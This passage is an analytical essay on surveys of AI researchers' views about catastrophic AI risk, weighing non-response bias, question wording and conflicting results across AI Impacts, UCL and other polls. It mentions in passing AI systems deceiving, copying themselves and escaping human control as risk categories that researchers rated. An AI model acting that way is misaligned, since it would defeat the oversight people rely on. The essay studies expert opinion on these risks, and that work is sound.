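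Some evidence on recognition comes from 2022, when Grace tried different combinations of names and logos on the invitations to raise the response rate. The organizations were the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI catastrophe for longer than almost anyone. Some invitations carried none of them. Each combination of logos drew replies from 8 to 9 percent of recipients, before reminders raised the survey's response rate to 17 percent. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, and Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the email as she went, and concentrated on whatever seemed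 to be working.

The trials make it unlikely that a logo greatly changed the number of replies, but they are much weaker evidence about who replied. If the MIRI logo had attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten unworried ones, the response rate would have been the same but the results would have been badly skewed. Grace could have detected that only by comparing the answers given under each logo, and the batches were too small for much of a comparison. Her better argument is that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5 percent in 2016, when few people had heard of MIRI and almost nobody had heard of AI Impacts.

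Some people decided whether to reply after seeing the questions. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them (15 percent) left without answering anything. They could see three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace concludes that the possible bias here is small, which is right for the share of concerned researchers but less so for the median. The 492 surely didn't all think alike, since people abandon surveys for unrelated reasons. But if all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, the share who gave it 5 percent or more would fall from 58 to 49 percent, and the median would fall just below 5 percent.

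### Money and unfinished surveys

Payment helps reduce bias because it gives people a reason to reply that is unrelated to their opinions. Somebody who finds AI risk silly may still take a 16-minute survey for $50. In the 2023 pilot, the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid group.

The pilot measured how many people replied, but comparing the answers of the paid and unpaid groups would have been more informative. If payment draws in people who are indifferent to the topic, and those people are less worried about AI, the paid group should have given lower risk estimates. With about a thousand invitations in each group, the comparison would have been rough, but it would have directly tested whether the results depend on who chose to reply.

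lilly proposed going further, by drawing a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering each of them $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. The principle behind the proposal is sound, because a small sample with a high response rate can be worth more than a large one with a low rate. If 60 percent of a random sample had replied, and 58 percent of those had given an extremely bad outcome at least 5 percent, then at least 35 percent of the whole sample would hold that view whatever the others thought. The corresponding minimum for the actual survey is far lower, as will be seen. Grace herself lists paying some respondents much more than $50 among the things AI Impacts could still do to measure the bias.

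People who start a survey but don't finish it are a separate problem. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few unworried people could have dropped out. Grace worked through the worst case, in which the least worried 5 percent left before the direct question on extinction or disempowerment and the next least worried 5 percent skipped it, and found that the median would still have been 5 percent. She also argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions on extinction, many others would have quit on reaching them, which didn't happen. I would not put much weight on that argument, because someone fifteen minutes into a paid survey has good reason to finish.

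The 2022 wave had a much higher dropout rate. Only 536 of 738 respondents (73 percent) finished, and 559 answered the five-outcome question. Of these, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 38 percent in 2023, and the mean estimate was 14 percent, compared with 9 percent. Unworried people may have dropped out more often in 2022, which would explain part of the difference. But even if all 179 people who didn't answer the question would have said less than 10 percent, 36 percent of the wave would have given 10 percent or more, close to the 2023 result.

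### Comparing the people who replied with those who didn't

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and searched public sources for their gender, region, citations, the year they began their PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

The respondents were more academic, more junior and more male than the researchers AI Impacts invited, much as Margaret Mitchell and lilly had guessed. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

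These gaps distort the results only if the groups also hold different opinions, and on the extinction questions the differences were mostly small. The median was 5 percent in both industry and academia, so having too few people from industry does not change it. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about one in ten people in either sample. If women were 10 percent of the field but 7 percent of respondents, and the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance were 20 percentage points lower among women (a deliberately large assumption), correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share by 0.6 points. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10 percent to extinction or disempowerment, against 5 percent for Europe and North America, so the low response from Asia probably made the results slightly too optimistic.

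This deals with bias from gender, region, seniority or employer. It can't deal with the bias lilly described, because a researcher's opinion of AI risk isn't on her university web page. Two male assistant professors in Toronto with 400 citations each look identical in such a comparison, even if one replied because he was frightened of AI and the other deleted the email because he wasn't.

AI Impacts has one small piece of direct evidence from people who declined its survey. In 2024 it added a link through which they could say why. Only twelve people out of thousands used it, and two of them named consequences they wanted to prevent: one didn't want to help the case for slowing AI down, and the other thought that long-term risks take attention from problems in society now. Grace guesses from this that something like 10 percent of non-respondents might have such motives, though she thinks it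 unlikely. If they did, and all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent while the other non-respondents answered just as the respondents did, the 2023 share who put it at 5 percent or more would fall from 58 to 53 percent. That would still be a majority, but twelve volunteers are a poor guide to how common boycotts are.

### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

The best check for committed worriers is a question in the survey itself. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five answers ran from "very little" (explained as "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" (a particular interest). Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal". Almost everyone who works professionally on preventing AI catastrophe would have chosen it, so they made up at most about a tenth of the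 sample. If all of that tenth had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, 53 percent of the remaining respondents would still have done so.

Grace then looked only at people who had answered "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to warn others about it, or to know who Katja Grace is. This is strong evidence against the idea that activists produced the 5 percent median.

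The check covers the higher figures less well. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9 percent, so if they replied more often than others, they will have raised the mean and the share of answers at 10 percent or more. The researchers who had hardly thought about AI risk were also volunteers. Some such researchers will find the idea plausible when they hear it and others will find it ridiculous, and the two groups may not have answered the email equally often. The check shows that strong interest in the subject was not needed to produce the result, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias towards people who enjoy speculating about the future.

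In a reply to lilly, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he thought non-response was a smaller problem than the fact that typical machine learning researchers had not considered the impacts of AI very seriously. He thought the survey recorded their first reaction.

### How much bias would it take?

None of the checks can show what the non-respondents think, but we can calculate how much their views would have to differ from the respondents' to change the overall result. The figures below are calculations, not survey results, and use the 2023 five-outcome question. Of the 2,704 people who answered it, 57.8 percent (about 1,560) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The other 15,750 or so of the 18,459 people reached count as non-respondents. The calculations take all answers at face value and apply only to the people AI Impacts reached, not to everyone who works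 on AI.

| Assumed share of non-respondents who would say 5% or more | Resulting share of everyone reached | How much likelier people who say 5% or more must have been to reply |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (same as respondents) | 58% | equally likely |
| 49% | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 29% (half the respondents' share) | 33% | 2.8 times |
| 0% | 8.5% | 15 times |

The last row gives the lowest possible share. It assumes that no non-respondent would have said 5 percent or more, which makes the 1,560 respondents who did 8.5 percent of the people reached. This assumption is absurd, since it requires every such researcher at six major venues to have seen the email and answered it within about ten days, while only 7 percent of the rest did. Still, non-response cannot bring the share below 8.5 percent, and 1,560 published researchers are enough to refute the version of the outsider claim that says no one in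 the field is concerned.

The second row shows that the median stays at 5 percent only if about 49 percent or more of the non-respondents would also say at least 5. A modest bias in who replied would break this condition. If researchers who put the risk at 5 percent or more were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, the true median would be on the edge of falling below 5 percent, and any stronger bias would push it lower. Christiano pointed out that academics and junior authors were about 1.5 times as likely to reply as people in industry and senior authors. Opinions about AI could well affect reply rates by a similar amount, so the claim that the median AI researcher says 5 percent is less secure than the thousands of answers behind it suggest.

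A large concerned minority is much harder to explain away by who chose to reply. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to say 5 percent or more, the overall share would still be about a third. For the 10 percent threshold, which 38 percent of respondents met, the same assumption gives an overall share of 22 percent. If no non-respondents met that threshold, the share would be 5.6 percent.

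Christiano had done a similar calculation for the stricter threshold of 10 percent or more. He estimated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be 20 percent rather than the survey's 40 percent or so, but he thought even a twofold effect would be surprising. Views on AI risk are one of many traits that might affect whether someone answers an email about AI progress, and those traits can't all have large effects. He guessed that the true share was between 30 and 50 percent. He was relying on experience with other data and is himself worried about AI, and lilly was right that nobody in the discussion had measured the effect. But the skeptic also has to claim a strong bias, because for the true share at this threshold to be one researcher in ten, concerned people would have to be about five and a half times as likely to reply to an invitation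 that never mentioned risk.

AI Impacts also defends the response rate as normal for a survey of this kind. It cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26 percent across 199 surveys and expected about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4 percent. These comparisons are fair to the organizers, who seem to have worked harder than most to get replies, but a typical amount of non-response can still bias the results.

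### Who paid for the survey

Scientific American reported another suspicion, that money from backers of effective altruism had influenced how the survey asked about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruism's campaigns, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. Grace answered that she could do little about a complaint that she and her colleagues were effective altruists. She added that she had written one of the best collections of arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that opinions at AI Impacts varied more than people think.

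In the FAQ she also argues that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so nobody needs to please a particular funder. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to create some. I find the second argument convincing. The first is weaker, since money may be easy to find partly because funders who worry about AI expect the results to interest them.

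Funders can't change researchers' answers, and AI Impacts registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymized answers, so outsiders can redo the calculations. The organizers do control which questions they ask and how they word them. Critics have a case on wording, because the 2023 medians for extinction or disempowerment ranged from 5 to 10 percent depending on the variant. Their case is weaker on the choice of questions. Half of the respondents were asked about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before they saw the word "extinction", and these everyday harms came out as the bigger worries. An organization that wanted to make extinction look like the field's main concern could have left those questions out.

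### Is the 2024 wave comparable?

The 2024 wave should be considered separately from the earlier waves because its response rate was lower and its median for extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent, twice the 2023 figure for the any-cause variant. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since it lists 2,778 respondents for 2023 a few lines later.

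The response rate fell from 15 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but part of the drop may come from how the rates were calculated. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses, or 10.3 percent. The 2023 rate excludes addresses that bounced, and including them would lower it to 13.8 percent. If the 2024 rate includes bounced addresses, the comparable drop is from about 14 to about 10 percent.

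The response rate is even harder to interpret because the team invited some people by mistake and discarded roughly 470 replies from them. The 1,580 remaining replies are 8 percent of all the addresses, including those of people invited by mistake. The rate among the intended researchers could be anywhere from 8 percent to well above 10 percent, depending on how many invitations were mistakes.

A smaller response leaves more room for bias. In 2024, 1,489 people answered a variant of the direct question, and 51 percent of them, about 760, gave 10 percent or more. If everyone else invited would have given less than 10 percent, the overall share at 10 percent or more would be 3.8 percent of the 19,874 addresses. The same calculation for the three variants in 2023 gives 6.6 percent. The 2024 median is also the most sensitive to this bias in the series. Because only 51 percent of answers were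 10 percent or more, the corrected median would fall below 10 percent if researchers who gave such answers were just 5 percent more likely to reply than the others.

A small change in who replied could also explain the rise since 2023. The share of answers at 10 percent or more went from about 47 to 51 percent. If concerned researchers' likelihood of replying, relative to other researchers', had grown by about a fifth between the two waves, the whole rise would have appeared without anyone changing their mind. That could have happened, since many more people knew by December 2024 what the survey was famous for. But its fame could also have drawn in skeptics who wanted to correct the record.

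Other answers from 2024 give little sign that the respondents were a more anxious group. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority was 72 percent, compared with 70 percent the year before. Concern about false information fell from 86 to 83 percent, and concern about the manipulation of public opinion fell from 79 to 77. If many worried researchers had joined the sample, these figures should have risen too. The exception is the share who would feel most optimistic if AI progress were much slower, which rose from 5 to 9 percent.

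The 2024 wave is good evidence that the 2023 results were not a fluke, because a new round of invitations, with a lower response rate, again produced a group in which about half gave at least 10 percent. But a change in who replied could account for the whole rise, so the wave is poor evidence of a trend. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably also underrepresented, since they publish less and less at the six venues, and weighting the replies cannot correct for the absence of people who are no longer on the list.

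## Do other surveys of AI researchers find the same?

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists 19 surveys, the earliest from 1972, that asked experts when human-level machines would arrive. Far fewer surveys have asked what would happen afterwards, and those outside the AI Impacts series seem to give opposite answers. A sizeable minority of researchers take catastrophe seriously when asked how likely or plausible it is, though the minority is somewhat smaller than in the AI Impacts results. About one in thirty names extinction when asked what worries them most.

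### The five-outcome question in 2019

Zhang's team ran the closest thing to an independent repeat of the AI Impacts survey. In September 2019 they wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 (20 percent) replied. They also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. Across both groups, 373 people answered the five-outcome question. Their median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in every AI Impacts wave from 2016 to 2023.

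Allan Dafoe, a co-author, had told Etzioni in print that experts do worry, so the lower figure didn't come from a team that wanted to play down the risk.

A median of 2 percent means that at least 187 of the 373 answers were 2 percent or less, so at most 186, just under half, were 5 percent or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58 percent were. With 373 answers the margin of error is about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 8 points. The gap could be much larger, because the median doesn't show how far below half the share was.

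A likelier cause is the kind of machine respondents were asked to consider. Zhang and colleagues asked the newly contacted authors about machines that do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Impacts definition is stricter because it covers every task. A system that beats the average accountant and translator is less likely to overpower humanity than one that also beats every general, virologist and hacker. The date of the survey explains less, because the median was 5 percent even in 2016, when AI was weaker than in 2019.

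The 2019 survey also had more missing answers. A technical error left some questions out of some questionnaires, and the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. Partly because of the error, 214 of the 524 newly contacted respondents never answered the questions about dates, and only about six in ten of all respondents answered the question about outcomes, compared with 97 percent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found, much as AI Impacts did later, that respondents had fewer influential papers and more often worked in universities. They saw no worrying level of bias in this, but neither comparison could measure differences of opinion.

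The 2019 survey adds to the doubt that the reply rates raised about the 5 percent median. The typical author at these conferences seems to put the chance of the worst outcome at a few percent, and whether the median is 2 or 5 percent depends on how that outcome is defined and who replies. The survey is much weaker evidence that concerned researchers are a tiny fringe, since the median could be 2 percent whether 10 percent or 45 percent of researchers gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

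### Plausible catastrophes and loss of control

The NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a list of contested statements. It ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that most of the field was optimistic about its own effects, but a "substantial minority" saw plausible risks of a major global catastrophe. The figure usually quoted is 36 percent, the share who agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century.

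That figure is hard to convert into the terms of the AI Impacts surveys because "plausible" has no number attached. Two people who both think the chance is 2 percent may disagree about whether that is plausible. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which makes the statement easier to accept than one about extinction. But the statement covers only decisions that AI systems make, so a respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could reject it and still expect a catastrophe. AI Impacts surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors the same summer, and 48 percent of those who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. The two results differ, but in both surveys the concerned group is far more than one researcher in fifty.

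The metasurvey also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer, and on some questions the guesses were far off. For instance, a large majority thought that NLP researchers should pay more attention to neighboring fields, but they greatly underestimated how many others agreed. Although that example doesn't concern catastrophe, it is a reason to discount researchers' impressions of their colleagues' views, both that of the computer science professor who felt that the AI Impacts results didn't match what colleagues say and those of researchers who are sure that everybody in their department is frightened.

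A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the polling firm Generation Lab worked with the news site Axios and Syracuse University on the *A.I. Experts Survey*. Between 14 July and 6 August 2023, the firm emailed an online questionnaire to professors at 65 of the top 100 computer science programs in the United States. Its methodology page gives the number of responses as 218, while its press release and the university's account give 213. The page gives no response rate, so it is hard to judge Generation Lab's (2023) claim in the release that the sample was representative.

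Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reported that the professors were split over whether and when AI will escape human control, but agreed that it needs regulation. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (2023) reports that 37 percent favored a new federal "Department of AI", 22 percent a global organization or treaty, and 16 percent Congress. The poll is modest evidence that loss of control was an open question among computer scientists at leading universities. It doesn't show how many thought it would be catastrophic, since a professor can expect AI to escape human control without expecting disaster, and can want a regulator because of other problems, such as biased hiring software.

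### Three percent

The best evidence on the other side comes from Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), who study the sociology of science and technology. They published results in March 2025 in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*, and a year later in a paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper's abstract, "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks".

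The team collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories on arXiv, a website where AI researchers post their papers, often before peer review. They extracted 165,226 authors from these articles and emailed a random sample of 99,516 an invitation and two reminders in June and July 2024, without offering payment. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 people). Of those invited, 5.3 percent (5,318) finished, and the analysis uses the 4,260 (4.3 percent) who finished and had consented.

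This is a broader population than the researchers AI Impacts surveys, who have published at six leading venues. It also includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations.

The 3 percent comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories, and the team revised the scheme before coding all the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. They put 3.4 percent of the answers, or about 126, under existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. Malicious use ranked first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1).

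AI Impacts would probably count some answers in several nearby categories as concern about catastrophe. These categories are "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0), "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0). One respondent feared "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable. This is close to the wording of the AI Impacts question, but the UCL team did not file it under existential risk. Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12 percent. That is an upper limit, because one answer may carry several codes and because some of the worries, such as an AI system making high-stakes decisions without sharing its users' interests, fall well short of the end of humanity. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that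 the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

Even at 12 percent, catastrophe would be far from the main worry of the AI researchers in the UCL survey. Merging categories also raises the share for everyday harms, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Karanam's title goes further. It asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not". By the same reasoning, her table would show that researchers are also unconcerned about bias, privacy and the data companies use to train their models, since only 4.5, 4.0 and 1.1 percent of answers named these as the biggest worry. But O'Donovan and colleagues have direct evidence that most researchers are concerned about training data. Elsewhere in the same questionnaire, more than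 65 percent of respondents wanted limits on its use, either explicit permission from the creators or a right to opt out. When respondents ticked possible harms from a list, use of data without consent was among the top three.

Etzioni made a similar mistake in 2016, when he asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive and reported their answers as views on whether it was a threat. Karanam treats answers about researchers' greatest worry as evidence of whether a worry exists at all.

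The UCL data suggest that some researchers don't think of extinction because they doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person across most tasks, will come. The team asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51 percent of all respondents agreed while 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1), and those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype (10 percent against 2). The five-outcome question tells people to suppose that such machines exist, so even those who would never have raised the subject give a number. The open question doesn't tell them to suppose this, so those who doubt that AGI will come have no reason to write about what it might do.

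### AI Impacts objects to the UCL survey

The two teams have criticized each other. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its request for probabilities "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers". The second complaint is mistaken, because the AI Impacts answers on extinction or disempowerment ranged from 0 to more than 70 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues also write that the survey doesn't allow for other framings of concern, but Grace and colleagues asked about 11 scenarios, including inequality and authoritarian control, and more than half of the respondents thought several of them deserved substantial concern. The complaint about privileged access is fairer, because skill at training neural networks doesn't make anyone a good judge of what will happen to humanity.

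For its part, AI Impacts argued in October 2025 that its own methods were better in almost every respect than those behind the first UCL report. It made four points:

- The UCL response rate was 4 percent and AI Impacts' was 15.
- UCL reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.
- The UCL team had selected the survey population itself and had not described it openly.
- It had apparently thrown out 20 percent of the completed surveys.

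O'Donovan and colleagues mention the criticism in a footnote of the 2026 paper as "an interesting response", but don't rebut it. Their methods section does answer some of it. They name the four categories, the dates and the random draw, so the population is no longer obscure. They also say they kept only completed surveys from respondents who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which would account for the missing fifth.

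The gap in response rates is also smaller than AI Impacts made it appear. Its 15 percent counts everyone who answered at least one question. The share who finished was 14 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for the UCL survey. Some of the UCL email addresses came from papers more than four years old, and unlike AI Impacts, the UCL paper doesn't subtract messages that bounced. Still, the UCL team got well under half the response rate, didn't pay respondents, and describes no comparison between people who replied and people who didn't. The team acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly typical.

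AI Impacts has mostly fair objections to how the UCL team collected its answers, but they don't change the 3 percent figure much. If researchers whose main worry is extinction were only half as likely as everyone else to answer the UCL survey, the true share would be 6.6 percent instead of 3.4, and extinction would still rank below malicious use, misuse and misinformation. The results differ mainly because the surveys used different questions.

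### How one researcher can give both answers

Imagine a researcher called Lena who builds software that reads medical scans. She is nearly certain that faked videos will damage elections within a few years. She thinks there is about an even chance that her brother, a translator, will lose his job to a machine. She expects machines to outdo people at everything around 2070, and if that ever happens, she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that humanity will die out or suffer something equally bad.

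A researcher can give different impressions in the AI Impacts and UCL surveys without contradicting herself. Suppose Lena, asked by AI Impacts to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, puts 5 percent on the worst. She is then one of the 58 percent who gave it at least that much. When the UCL team asks for the one thing that worries her most, she types "fake news". They classify this as misinformation, so she is not among the 3.4 percent. The first question asked her for a probability, while the second led her to name the harm that is nearest, most certain and most familiar.

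The UCL question is about worry, and most people don't worry in proportion to probability multiplied by deaths. A homeowner may insure against a fire but lose sleep only over the mortgage. Many effective altruists do weigh risks by expected deaths, and one could object on those grounds that she should have typed "extinction". With about eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is equivalent on average to 400 million deaths, far more than faked videos could plausibly cause.

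The objection does have some force against the AI Impacts numbers, though. Five percent is a huge probability for the end of humanity, and we might expect someone who firmly believed it to bring it up unprompted more often than one time in thirty. That so few do is some evidence that many of the 5 percent answers are closer to the first reactions Christiano described than to settled beliefs. It is weak evidence for a number near zero, because people also seldom mention other grave and distant dangers when asked what bothers them.

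Conversely, a colleague of Lena's might put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and still name it as her greatest worry because she thinks nothing else is as bad. So the researchers in the 3.4 percent aren't necessarily those with the highest estimates, and nobody can calculate one figure from the other.

The two teams' results agree on the order of worries. The AI Impacts respondents also put false information well above badly aligned or catastrophic AI. One would expect this if many of those who gave extinction a 5 or 10 percent chance were like Lena, but it doesn't show how many were.

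### When catastrophe means a million deaths

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) seems to show far more alarm than any survey so far. It questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read what the others wrote, and could revise their ratings. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a scale from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years up to late 2030. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments carry on as now. The average was 21.5 percent for "dangerous capabilities", which covers deception, weapons development and self-copying by AI systems. Even with practical safeguards, the panel gave all 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

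"Catastrophic" means something much weaker here than in the AI Impacts surveys. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage, and extinction would kill about eight thousand times as many people as the threshold requires. An expert who expects one disastrous software failure in the banking system by 2030 can give a high figure without fearing for humanity's survival, and Lena might well do so because she worries about elections.

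The paper cautions that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match, that panel members may have fixed on whichever harm was easiest to count, and that small changes in the scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line. It presents the numbers as a summary of belief, not as measured frequencies. The figures can't be meaningfully added together because, as the paper notes, the risks overlap heavily. For example, a bioweapon made with the help of AI could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but because of the overlap the panel need not believe the overall chance is anywhere near that high.

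Unlike the respondents to the other surveys, the panel is also not a sample of AI researchers. A Delphi study uses chosen experts, and most of these 272 people are listed among the paper's authors. The results can show how the panel ranks 24 risks against each other, but not how common any view is among people who build or study AI.

### A poll of 103 researchers

The newest poll came from the publication Cybernews. The fullest account is *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of the greatest AI risk"), from the Romanian technology site Playtech. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI answered an online questionnaire. Work on a preprint, which does not need peer review, was enough to qualify.

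Of those asked, 30.4 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 percent thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent thought it not at all plausible. When asked about the pace of development, 39.2 percent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems and 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt.

Playtech gives neither a response rate nor any explanation of how Cybernews found the 103 respondents. These omissions matter more than the small sample. A random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 points, which would leave the main findings intact. But if Cybernews advertised the poll, or wrote to people who had already spoken about AI risk, the bias could be of any size and the margin of error would not measure it. Playtech mentions that some respondents work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI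 systems pursue the goals people intend. These specialists are more likely than other researchers to think about catastrophe, and without the recruitment method, readers can't tell whether the sample included three of them or forty. The fieldwork also took place within weeks of OpenAI's announcement that it was pausing the training of its latest models, when the subject was all over the news.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on the news site Digital Journal, seems to describe the same poll, since the 39.2 and 15.7 percent add up to the "more than half" he reports as favoring slowing or stopping. He takes the poll to suggest that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". That may be true, but a poll with an unknown method can't establish it, and the larger surveys had found unease well beyond the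 campaigners years before.

The Cybernews poll is more useful as an illustration, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Nearly 64 percent found a major risk to humanity from self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible. When asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, only 20.4 percent chose misalignment, while 37.9 percent chose misuse by people and 28.2 percent chose structural effects such as the concentration of power. The 103 respondents may not be representative, but many of them, like Lena, must have found the risk plausible while considering another risk greater.

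Their answers also show that ranking risks can hide concern about catastrophe. Cybernews listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of misuse, so a respondent terrified of an engineered plague would choose misuse. Some of the 10.6 percent whom the UCL team classified under malicious use probably also fear a catastrophe. The any-cause variant of the AI Impacts question avoids this problem.

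### Which survey answers which question

The table sorts the surveys by what they can show. The last column indicates whether each result is evidence of how many researchers think a catastrophe is possible or of how high they rank it among their worries.

| Survey and year of fieldwork | Who answered | Main result | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 373 NeurIPS and ICML authors | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome | Possibility |
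| *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022 | Researchers in natural language processing | 36% think a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible | Possibility |
| Generation Lab, 2023 | 213 or 218 US computer science professors | Split over whether AI will escape human control | Possibility, weakly |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 3.4% name existential risk as their main worry | Rank |
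| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Panel of 272 experts | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks, with a low bar for catastrophe | Rank, within the panel |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 authors, recruitment unknown | 64% find a major risk plausible, 20% put misalignment first | Both, with little weight |

The fringe version of the outsider claim is about what researchers consider possible, so the most relevant evidence comes from other teams' surveys from 2019 and 2022. This evidence is thinner than that from AI Impacts and gives lower figures, but the surveys used different wordings and still found a concerned minority too large to call a fringe. The UCL survey has little bearing on that version. It does refute the claim that fear of extinction dominates AI researchers' thinking, which some people have taken from headlines about the AI Impacts surveys.

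Two other surveys support neither side, though either would be easy to cite for one. In the winter of 2024 to 2025 the AAAI, the society whose Fellows Etzioni had polled, published the opinions of 475 people alongside an expert report. They were mostly academics (67 percent) and North Americans (53 percent), according to The Decoder. Of these respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That opinion concerns one route to AGI and, at most, its date, so a researcher who holds it may still fear AI developed another way.

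The other is a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize. Its response rate was 8 percent. Bao's team grouped the scientists by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 40.9 percent, saw a great deal of both, and 20.6 percent were simply positive. This is evidence against the view that AI researchers have no worries about AI. But the questions were about AI's effects on society in general, and someone can rate those risks as high because of jobs and privacy alone.

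The most direct test would be to ask the same random sample both the probability question and the worry question, and most of the data for it already exist. The published answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey include both kinds of response from about half of the participants. Anyone could count how many of those who answered 5 or 10 percent also thought an AI catastrophe deserved extreme concern, and how many, like Lena, were more worried about fake news.

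## Do researchers think that public concern rests on misunderstanding?

AI Impacts has also asked researchers what they make of other people's worries, and the answers are the best evidence for the outsider claim in the whole series. In 2023 it asked about a quarter of its respondents, chosen at random, to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research". Of the 671 who answered, 55 percent said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Grace and colleagues report these answers for the two waves:

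| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
| Not much | 14% | 15% |
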